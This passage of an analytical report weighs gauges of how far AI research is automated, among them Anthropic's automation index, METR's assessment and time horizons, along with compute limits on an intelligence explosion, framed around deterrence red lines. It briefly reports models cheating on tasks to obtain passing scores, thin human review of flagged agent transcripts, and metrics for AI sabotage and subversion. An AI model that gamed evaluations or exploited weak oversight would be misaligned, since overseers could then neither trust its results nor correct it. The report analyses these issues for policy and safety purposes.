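In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published estimates of how much of their own research AI has taken over. The two companies hold the internal records that a rival government would want. Outside groups published other estimates. If the estimates agreed, a state could choose one and announce a limit on it.

People disagree about what to measure when gauging automation. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation. Some observers see the spread of such use as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of older software tools.

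### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company starts from records of its staff's work, including Slack messages, and rates tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At AL5 it would identify a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

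The result is the percentage of work at each level. Anthropic reported that 26% of its research and development work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which required judging how much direction people gave in a chain of messages. Switching to a model that gives higher ratings could by itself raise the index. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 also depends on how closely people direct the work, so the index rises when staff step back, whether because Claude has become more reliable or because they are busy.

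It is not a measure of speed either. Suppose that the 26% were a share of researchers' time, that Claude's part of the work now took no time at all, and that everything else went at its old pace. Research would then go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work it does not lead, or smaller, because people may hand over the least important tasks first.

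AL5 is the level closest to MAIM's definition of an intelligence recursion, but a laboratory that had a person briefly approve each cycle of experiments could stay at AL4 indefinitely. Anthropic's figures on oversight, which Mint also reports, suggest that people already do little of the checking. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. The staff who gave the agents their tasks presumably looked at the results too, but the index does not record how carefully.

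### Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration

Anthropic also asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, a test closer to what rivals fear. It said in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that this had not happened.

Such a test needs a measure of progress, and Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. One can fit a line to the scores over time, let it bend at a chosen date, and divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it.

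The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the date chosen for the bend in the trend line. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, gives two of Anthropic's estimates. If the line bends at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it bends at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so a single strong model largely determines the second estimate.

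Even a well-measured acceleration may have little to do with automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Epoch's index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch links the change to the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. A state that had set its red line at a near-doubling of this growth rate would have had to respond to a change in training methods.

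Anthropic has to estimate AI's share of any acceleration, partly from how productive its staff say they are. It argued that to double overall progress, AI would have to raise productivity by roughly ten times as much as the company had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this conversion of productivity into progress. Redwood interprets Anthropic's claim as requiring people to work about 40 times as fast, but guesses that about 5 times as fast would be enough.

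The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls and interviews in the autumn, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is more than twice what Redwood thinks a doubling requires but less than a third of what Anthropic's argument implied, so the choice of threshold affects whether the reported gain is large enough. The figure probably should not be taken at face value, given how badly the developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed.

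METR has been able to study this question more closely than any other outsider. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and the people responsible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the METR staff on the project believed Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index the factor was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

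Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post about the assessment, reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

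METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and the result of Anthropic's test depends on that guess. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the gain of 1, so AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, just short of a doubling. If progress is three times as fast, AI accounts for 1.6 of the gain of 2, so AI alone would have made it 2.6 times as fast, well past a doubling. METR considers both overall speedups plausible.

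METR's staff lean towards thinking that Anthropic has already crossed some of its thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company was already past the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised the company's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

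### Tests of what agents can do

OpenAI gauged its automation by a milestone instead of a percentage. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), in the trade publication Help Net Security, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

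A simple count of interventions treats a one-line correction the same as a rescue, and it leaves out the tasks that failed. Still, the count does not fit well with the word "automated", and a rival who heard only the announcement would probably overestimate how far OpenAI had got.

METR's time horizon is the best-known outside measure of what agents can do alone. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human time, at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. A ten-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

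In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. Models sometimes cheat by getting a passing score without doing the task. Suppose a model tries a task ten times, solves it legitimately four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are discarded, and 70% if they count as successes. The task is beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. Because there are few long tasks to test on, such differences can change the estimated horizon enormously.

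The shortage of long tasks was already a problem. Anthropic quoted METR's assessment in June that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Any higher estimate depends on extrapolation. Even a reliable time horizon would measure only what a model can do, and a laboratory may have a capable model without giving it much of the research.

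Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing research itself in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 open research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

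With only two cases, the study cannot settle much. The judges had worked on the same questions, so they knew them unusually well but may also have favoured their own approach. The study does point to a gap that coding benchmarks don't measure, between carrying out a research project and producing a result that specialists accept. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic's unreleased models have closed this gap.

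### The readings side by side

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses models that outsiders can test, shows no sign of a recent acceleration. Its frontier has risen steadily since the change of 2024, at about 14 points a year according to an Epoch update with data to 1 September 2026. Mowshowitz explains how this fits with Anthropic speeding up. He says one could argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that scores for Anthropic's unreleased models make this untenable.

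| Gauge | Reading | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Claude leads 26% of research work and is fully autonomous in none | August |
| Anthropic's twofold test | Not met | September |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Progress about 2 times as fast; 1.3 or 3 plausible | October |
| Anthropic staff's own reports | About 12 times as productive with the best internal model | Autumn |
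| OpenAI's research intern | Achieved, but people intervened in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | September |
| METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | June |
| Kirgis and colleagues' research test | Experts rejected both results | July |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Steady growth since 2024 | September |

Some of these differences are harmless. A laboratory can hand a quarter of its work to AI while its agents still fail at open-ended research, because much of the work is not open-ended. Progress at one company can also speed up while the public frontier, which several companies share, continues to advance at its previous rate.

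But measures that address the same question also disagree. Kwa's estimates for Anthropic assumed that progress grows with labour to the power 0.55. On that assumption, researchers who really were 12 times as productive would make progress about 3.9 times as fast, which is above even the highest figure METR finds unsurprising. Either the staff overrate their gains or the formula is wrong for Anthropic, and an outsider cannot tell which.

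A red line would have produced a different crisis depending on which row it was drawn on. Anthropic passed "AI leads a quarter of the research" in August, and may or may not have passed "AI doubles the pace". Based on evidence from July, agents had not reached "AI produces research that experts accept". All three are reasonable definitions of "automated AI research".

### Fourteen metrics

In their March paper, Chan and colleagues propose a wider set of measurements for companies, governments and independent groups to track.

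| Kind | Metric | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. Research evaluations | How well AI does tasks such as replicating papers or picking ideas to test |
| Experimental | 2. Human–AI comparisons | How people, AI systems and mixed teams perform on the same tasks |
| Experimental | 3. Oversight red-teaming | How often a company's checks catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research |
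| Experimental | 4. Misalignment evaluations | Whether models tend to deceive, sabotage or cheat |
| Experimental | 5. Compute efficiency | How much less computing a given score takes each year |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | How researchers use AI and how much they think it helps |
| Survey | 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run |
| Operational | 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI |
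| Operational | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI's output, by how closely people reviewed it |
| Operational | 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research |
| Organisational | 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers |
| Organisational | 12. Use of compute | How computing is divided among research activities |
| Organisational | 13. Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending |
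| Organisational | 14. Permission lists | What AI may do, and with how much human approval |

Several of these cover things the published gauges miss. Permission lists and time records would help show whether human approval had become a formality. A rising capital share could reveal that a laboratory was replacing researchers with computing, even if it never called the change automation.

Chan and colleagues say that no single metric perfectly tracks automation or its effects. Headcount could rise as automation advances, because people may become more valuable until the last tasks are automated. A company could therefore keep hiring until shortly before it no longer needed human researchers. Staff surveys can miss gains on a task once researchers stop thinking of it as part of their job. Compute efficiency can improve for reasons other than automation, such as larger training runs.

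The March paper recommends reading the metrics together, so that one can make up for another's weakness. A larger role for AI in high-stakes decisions and a rise in defects in its output, for example, would be more worrying together than either would be alone. This is good advice for a company or a regulator, who can respond to a worrying pattern by asking further questions. But a state that threatens sabotage has to decide from the pattern whether to act, and its rival has to be able to predict that decision. The two sides would have to agree on a rule for combining fourteen measurements, and each would want the rule that made its own laboratories look less automated.

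### Why a laboratory would hide or bend its gauges

The companies that published these figures had little to fear from a high number, and some had reason to want one. Google presented recursive self-improvement to investors as good news, and METR did its work at Anthropic while the company was preparing to go public. Under MAIM, a high number could bring a cyberattack on a laboratory's data centers, which would give the laboratory a reason to report a low one. A rival could not be sure which incentive had shaped the figure.

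Hiding is the simpler response, and laboratories already do it for commercial reasons. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. The Chinese government would also have to rely on the judgment of METR, an American non-profit, when deciding whether to attack.

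A laboratory's silence about how far it has automated its research is not reliable evidence that it has crossed the line. A laboratory well below the line would gain by proving it, so a refusal to do so would be suspicious if secrecy had only one explanation. But McCandlish's reasons for secrecy would apply just as well to a laboratory far from full automation, so a rival that treated silence as guilt would risk attacking a project that had kept to the acceptable uses.

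A laboratory required to publish measures of its automation could adjust them to appear less automated. It could write permission lists that require approvals staff always grant, or report the time horizon that counts cheating as failure. Researchers might also understate AI's part in important decisions when asked. Chan and colleagues note that they could have reputational reasons to do so, and the threat of sabotage would give them a stronger one. Published measures could also change for innocent reasons. Anthropic expects its own to shift if companies coordinate on a slower pace, and foreign observers would struggle to tell an honest fall from a staged one.

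In the March paper, Chan and colleagues rate benchmark results and staff surveys as low in sensitivity, so companies would share them fairly readily. They rate AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, and defects, subversion incidents and headcount as moderately to highly sensitive. This makes the problem worse, because a rival would most easily obtain survey answers that may be badly wrong and benchmark scores that give little information about how a laboratory works.

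Compulsory reporting would help a government understand its own companies. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators to report. They recommend standardized reports to governments and outside auditors. The March paper suggests confidential reports, possibly as totals for the whole industry, for some of the most sensitive metrics. Confidentiality would give companies much less reason to conceal their figures, but it would also keep those figures from the foreign government making the threat, and an industry total would not show that government which laboratory to target.

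Without access, a rival can test only the models that a laboratory has released. The acceleration METR described came from unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October, so a rival relying on public models would have judged Anthropic by older systems than those Anthropic's researchers were using.

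## Whether compute and experiments limit the speedup from automation

A critic could accept that AI will take over most AI research and still object to making automation the trigger for sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear an intelligence recursion because they expect it to cause an intelligence explosion, an acceleration so sharp that years of progress take months or less. But the recursion might not cause an explosion. If progress continued at about its old pace after full automation, no state would suddenly pull ahead, and crossing an automation threshold would not justify a cyberattack.

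### Partial automation

Imagine that AI becomes able to do a share a of the work on a research project instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. The project then goes

1 / (1 − a)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and it is the arithmetic that turned Anthropic's 26% into a speedup of 1.35.

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Length of a 100-day project | Speedup |
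|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 days | 2 |
| 75% | 25 days | 4 |
| 90% | 10 days | 10 |
| 99% | 1 day | 100 |

The table shows why the automated share is a poor trigger: the effect of one percentage point depends heavily on the starting share. Going from 50% to 51% raises the speedup from 2 to 2.04, but going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100. A state that knew a rival's share to within one point, which is probably better than any laboratory knows its own, still could not tell a fiftyfold speedup from a hundredfold one. But the table also supports MAIM's focus on full autonomy, because a laboratory that has automated nine-tenths of its work is ten times as fast, and any larger speedup requires automating some of the last tenth.

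Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs AI's work and people's work in fixed proportions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops that assumption. If a laboratory can partly make up for a scarce kind of work with more of a plentiful kind, the most it can gain from automating a share a is

(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between research tasks. When σ is 0, the expression reduces to Amdahl's law. When σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, automating half of the tasks could multiply research output by up to 5.9, and automating 90% could multiply it by about 370. Even a state that knew the exact share of tasks automated would also need to know σ to estimate the speedup.

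These ceilings also assume unlimited AI labour. If the laboratory has only enough computing power (compute) to run AI labour equal to its human staff, it can at most double its research output, even if AI can do every task. This is because each newly automated task draws AI labour away from the others.

In their September paper, Chan and colleagues give a reason to think that leading companies are far from this limit. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day and that an AI system needs about 500,000 to do a researcher's day of work. That would be enough for about 20 million automated researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems. OpenAI would also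 have to take much of the compute for these automated researchers away from its customers.

### Returns to research effort

After full automation no human work is left to slow things down, and what matters is whether a growing AI workforce can keep up with the growing difficulty of the work. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed for innovation in general:

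dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves, since researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Once AI does all the research, better software also adds researchers, because a model that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Research effort E then grows in proportion to software efficiency A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

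Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as the returns to research effort,

r = λ / β.

If r is above 1, each improvement adds more research labour than the next improvement requires, and progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, it gradually slows.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with progress that fades.

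Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate under the average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β if nothing else slowed it. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 31%, so the next would take 76% as long. The second doubling would take 3.4 months, the fifth 1.5 months and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

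The result changes drastically if r is lower. If r is 0.73, the bottom of one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, and β stays the same, each doubling takes 21% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings take about eight years.

The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by about 2.6. Others who use this kind of equation, including Tadepalli, assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate. But lowering λ alone is probably too harsh a correction, because historical data constrain the ratio r better than they constrain λ or β separately. With r kept at its average of about 1.39 and λ set to 1, progress still becomes ten times as fast, but after about two years instead of one and a half.

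Chan and colleagues give other reasons to doubt the estimates of r. The estimates come from years in which companies were rapidly buying more compute, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on the chips. In that case r would be lower in an explosion driven by software alone. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour crudely, by counting the authors who had published in a field. Economists have tested this equation only on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds for a workforce that grows a hundredfold.

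### Experiments as a bottleneck

The calculation of r leaves out compute, which the critic thinks matters most. Testing an idea in AI research usually means training a model with some change and seeing whether it does better. AI can plan the experiment and interpret the result faster than people can, but the chips limit how fast the model trains. If a laboratory runs each batch of experiments for 24 hours, smarter agents do not shorten that time, though they may choose better experiments.

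The size of this effect depends on how far thinking can replace experimenting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort F with a constant-elasticity production function, the type of formula that earlier related code to human work:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

K is the compute used for research, L is intellectual labour, whether human or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. σ is now the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one does little without more of the other.

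Take γ as one half, hold compute fixed at 1 and start with labour at 1. For a σ of 0.5 the formula reduces to

F = 2 / (1 + 1/L).

As L grows without limit, F approaches 2, so even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would only double the laboratory's research effort, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. The table compares this case with two others.

| AI and human labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
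|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

The ceiling of 2 depends on the weight I put on compute, γ, as well as on σ. If γ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, unlimited labour would raise research effort tenfold.

Chan and colleagues argue that progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, so having ten times as many should matter too. But if labour and compute are complements, a laboratory can depend heavily on its researchers and still gain little from having many more. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, a tenfold cut in labour divides research effort by about 5.5, while a tenfold increase multiplies it by only 1.8.

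Whitfill and Wu show that σ largely determines whether software alone could cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies, and λ must exceed β. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can explode only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

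They tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, which would leave room for an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because frontier models are growing and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

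The two estimates conflict because compute became cheaper while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. If a unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper but the frontier model needs a hundred times as much of it, a frontier-sized experiment becomes ten times more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. Measured against the falling price of a unit of compute, this suggests that they were substituting compute for people, but measured against the rising price of a frontier-sized experiment, it suggests that they could not do without experiments.

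Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

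It is unclear whether researchers need experiments near the frontier scale. They can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these methods. If AI researchers became steadily better at extrapolating, a fixed stock of chips would support a growing number of useful experiments. A one-time improvement would raise the limit that compute places on the speedup but would not remove it.

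Compute is also growing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips increases about 3.3-fold a year. In the case where unlimited labour doubles research effort, tripling the chips triples the ceiling on research effort. A laboratory limited by experiments would therefore still move faster each year, but only as fast as it could obtain chips.

### Training runs, data and the last human tasks

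Some delays would remain even with plenty of chips. A frontier training run can take three months or more. A laboratory that spends three months preparing each model and three months training it could at most halve its cycle by automating the preparation. It could get around this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently to reach a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far either method can go.

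Data could also run short. Internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have reduced their reliance on it by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research, because an agent can change a training program and quickly measure whether it runs better. It works less well in biology, where feedback requires slow and expensive physical work.

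Progress might therefore accelerate in AI research and a few similar fields but not elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration weakens the link between automated research and general dominance, but it does not remove the danger. Cyberattack, like AI research, is digital and gives quick feedback, and Chan and colleagues mention cyberspace as a place where a modest lead could become decisive.

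AI might also speed up only some parts of AI research, which would produce a brief spurt of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose compute use is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI can reduce. If the two parts start out equal, eliminating that one would just halve the total. An agent that kept improving that part would report enormous gains on it while the system as a whole stopped improving.

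Even so, a few tasks that resist automation need not prevent an explosion. Tadepalli models a laboratory in which AI never automates everything, but the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking. Progress can accelerate indefinitely if that share shrinks quickly enough and AI labour also becomes more efficient quickly enough. Both conditions are necessary, because efficiency gains alone leave AI labour held up by the tasks that people still have to do, while automating more tasks without those gains spreads the same AI labour over more work.

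Tadepalli estimates one rate of return for the range of tasks and another for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. The return for the range of tasks is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency is 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs within their ranges. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

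The 49% figure does not account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied, because Tadepalli considers only the compute that runs AI researchers and says the analysis does not cover limits on experiments or training. Adding those limits could only lower the figure. The more useful result for deterrence is that progress could explode while people were still doing some of the research, and therefore before a rival had crossed MAIM's line.

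### How strong the feedback is now

Researchers can also ask how close today's laboratories are to the point at which progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs in their model when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

1. the return to research, which corresponds to r;
2. the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
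3. the number of index points gained from a given proportional improvement in algorithms.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate that the return of scores to compute is about 6.5. Each one-point gain in score must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have to become at least 15% more productive at research from that upgrade.

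The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's engineers later reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening.

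On their figures, staff would have to be about 12 times as productive for a 16-point improvement to meet the condition. Anthropic's staff reported about that gain in the autumn with the company's best internal model. Even if those reports are accurate, they would not mean that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because that model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8. At 20 points, staff would have to be about 22 times as productive.

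The conclusion also depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the return is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% they calculate. But research inputs may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the return, by an amount that nobody outside the company can calculate.

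### How short each cycle can get

Most of these models treat progress as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped to produce the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the feedback loop takes time, since a laboratory has to build a better AI model before that model can help with its successor. He calls this delay the generation time.

An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how a minimum time per cycle limits the speedup. Suppose AI researchers run on computers whose speed they are trying to double, and the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months, because people still have to manufacture chips.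 Speed never becomes infinite, but it eventually doubles every three months, which is sixteenfold a year.

Ord proves that growth of this kind can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is highly unlikely, because any way of improving AI probably takes some minimum amount of time. He finds it more plausible that progress would accelerate as cycles got shorter, settle into a much faster steady rate, and eventually level off. This would still be dangerous, because even a steady tenfold speedup would produce a decade of human-paced research each year.

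Ord also shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, a government could not confirm or rule out an explosion by measuring a rival's feedback loop for a few months and checking whether the returns exceeded 1. Weak returns at one stage can give way to strong returns later. Returns above 1 are still some evidence of an explosion, but near 1 a tiny difference in the true value leads to a completely different future, and measurements of AI ability are rough. Tadepalli's result of 1.07 is too close to 1 to settle the matter.

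A government that drew a red line at "accelerating progress" would also have to choose carefully which scale to measure progress on. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Even if both sides accepted the same test results, the line could be crossed on one scale and not on another.

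Ord suggests that governments might require laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the training that follows it. Generation time is more attractive to monitor than the share of work that AI does, because it has a natural unit and is closely tied to how fast progress can go. But it is no easier to observe from abroad, and a laboratory could release models at its usual intervals while running much shorter cycles internally.

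### Threatening over a possibility

If experiments tightly limit progress, full automation would bring a one-off gain, and a threat tied to it would target the wrong thing. A state could better predict a rival's future pace by counting its chips. But the gain might still be large compared with the few months that separate the United States and China, since six months at ten times the old pace would produce what used to take five years.

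If compute is not a tight limit and r is below 1, automation would bring a burst of progress that fades, so rivals would have some chance of catching up. If r is well above 1, Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about the danger, though on Tadepalli's model a red line at full autonomy may come too late.

No government can currently tell which of these is true, and asking experts would not settle it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier laboratories. The laboratory researchers know the technology best but also have the strongest incentive to believe in it. Only 25 of the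 182 people invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

A state may reasonably act without being certain of the harm. In the earlier example, a rival's full advance would do 1,000 units of harm and sabotage would do 100. Sabotage that ended the project for good would therefore be worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm was above 10%. In a METR study of August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that the growth of effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). These estimates and Tadepalli's 49% concern different events, and none is the chance that a rival becomes dominant. But they are on both sides of 10%, so two careful governments could reach opposite decisions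 from the same evidence.

The rival's beliefs matter even more, because a threat has to change the rival's decision. In the inequality p × G − C < V, a rival that expects experiments to hold back progress sees a small G. It has little reason to rush into full automation, so a modest threat would be enough. A rival that expects an explosion sees an enormous G and is the hardest to deter, unless it also fears losing control of the result.

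A state willing to act on the mere possibility of an explosion would also still not know where to draw the line. On present evidence, nobody can rule out an explosion at full automation, at 99% or at some lower share, and Ord's analysis suggests that watching a rival for longer might not help. A state that treated every possibility as a reason to strike would end up attacking ordinary AI development.

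## What happens when many laboratories and states cross the threshold together

The United States has several leading AI laboratories, China has others not far behind, and all of them are automating their research. A state that relies on deterrence would pick a certain level of AI research automation as the threshold that triggers its threat. The laboratories may all pass that threshold within a few months of one another, in which case the state that made the threat would have crossed its own red line.

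### Why a threat weakens when everyone crosses

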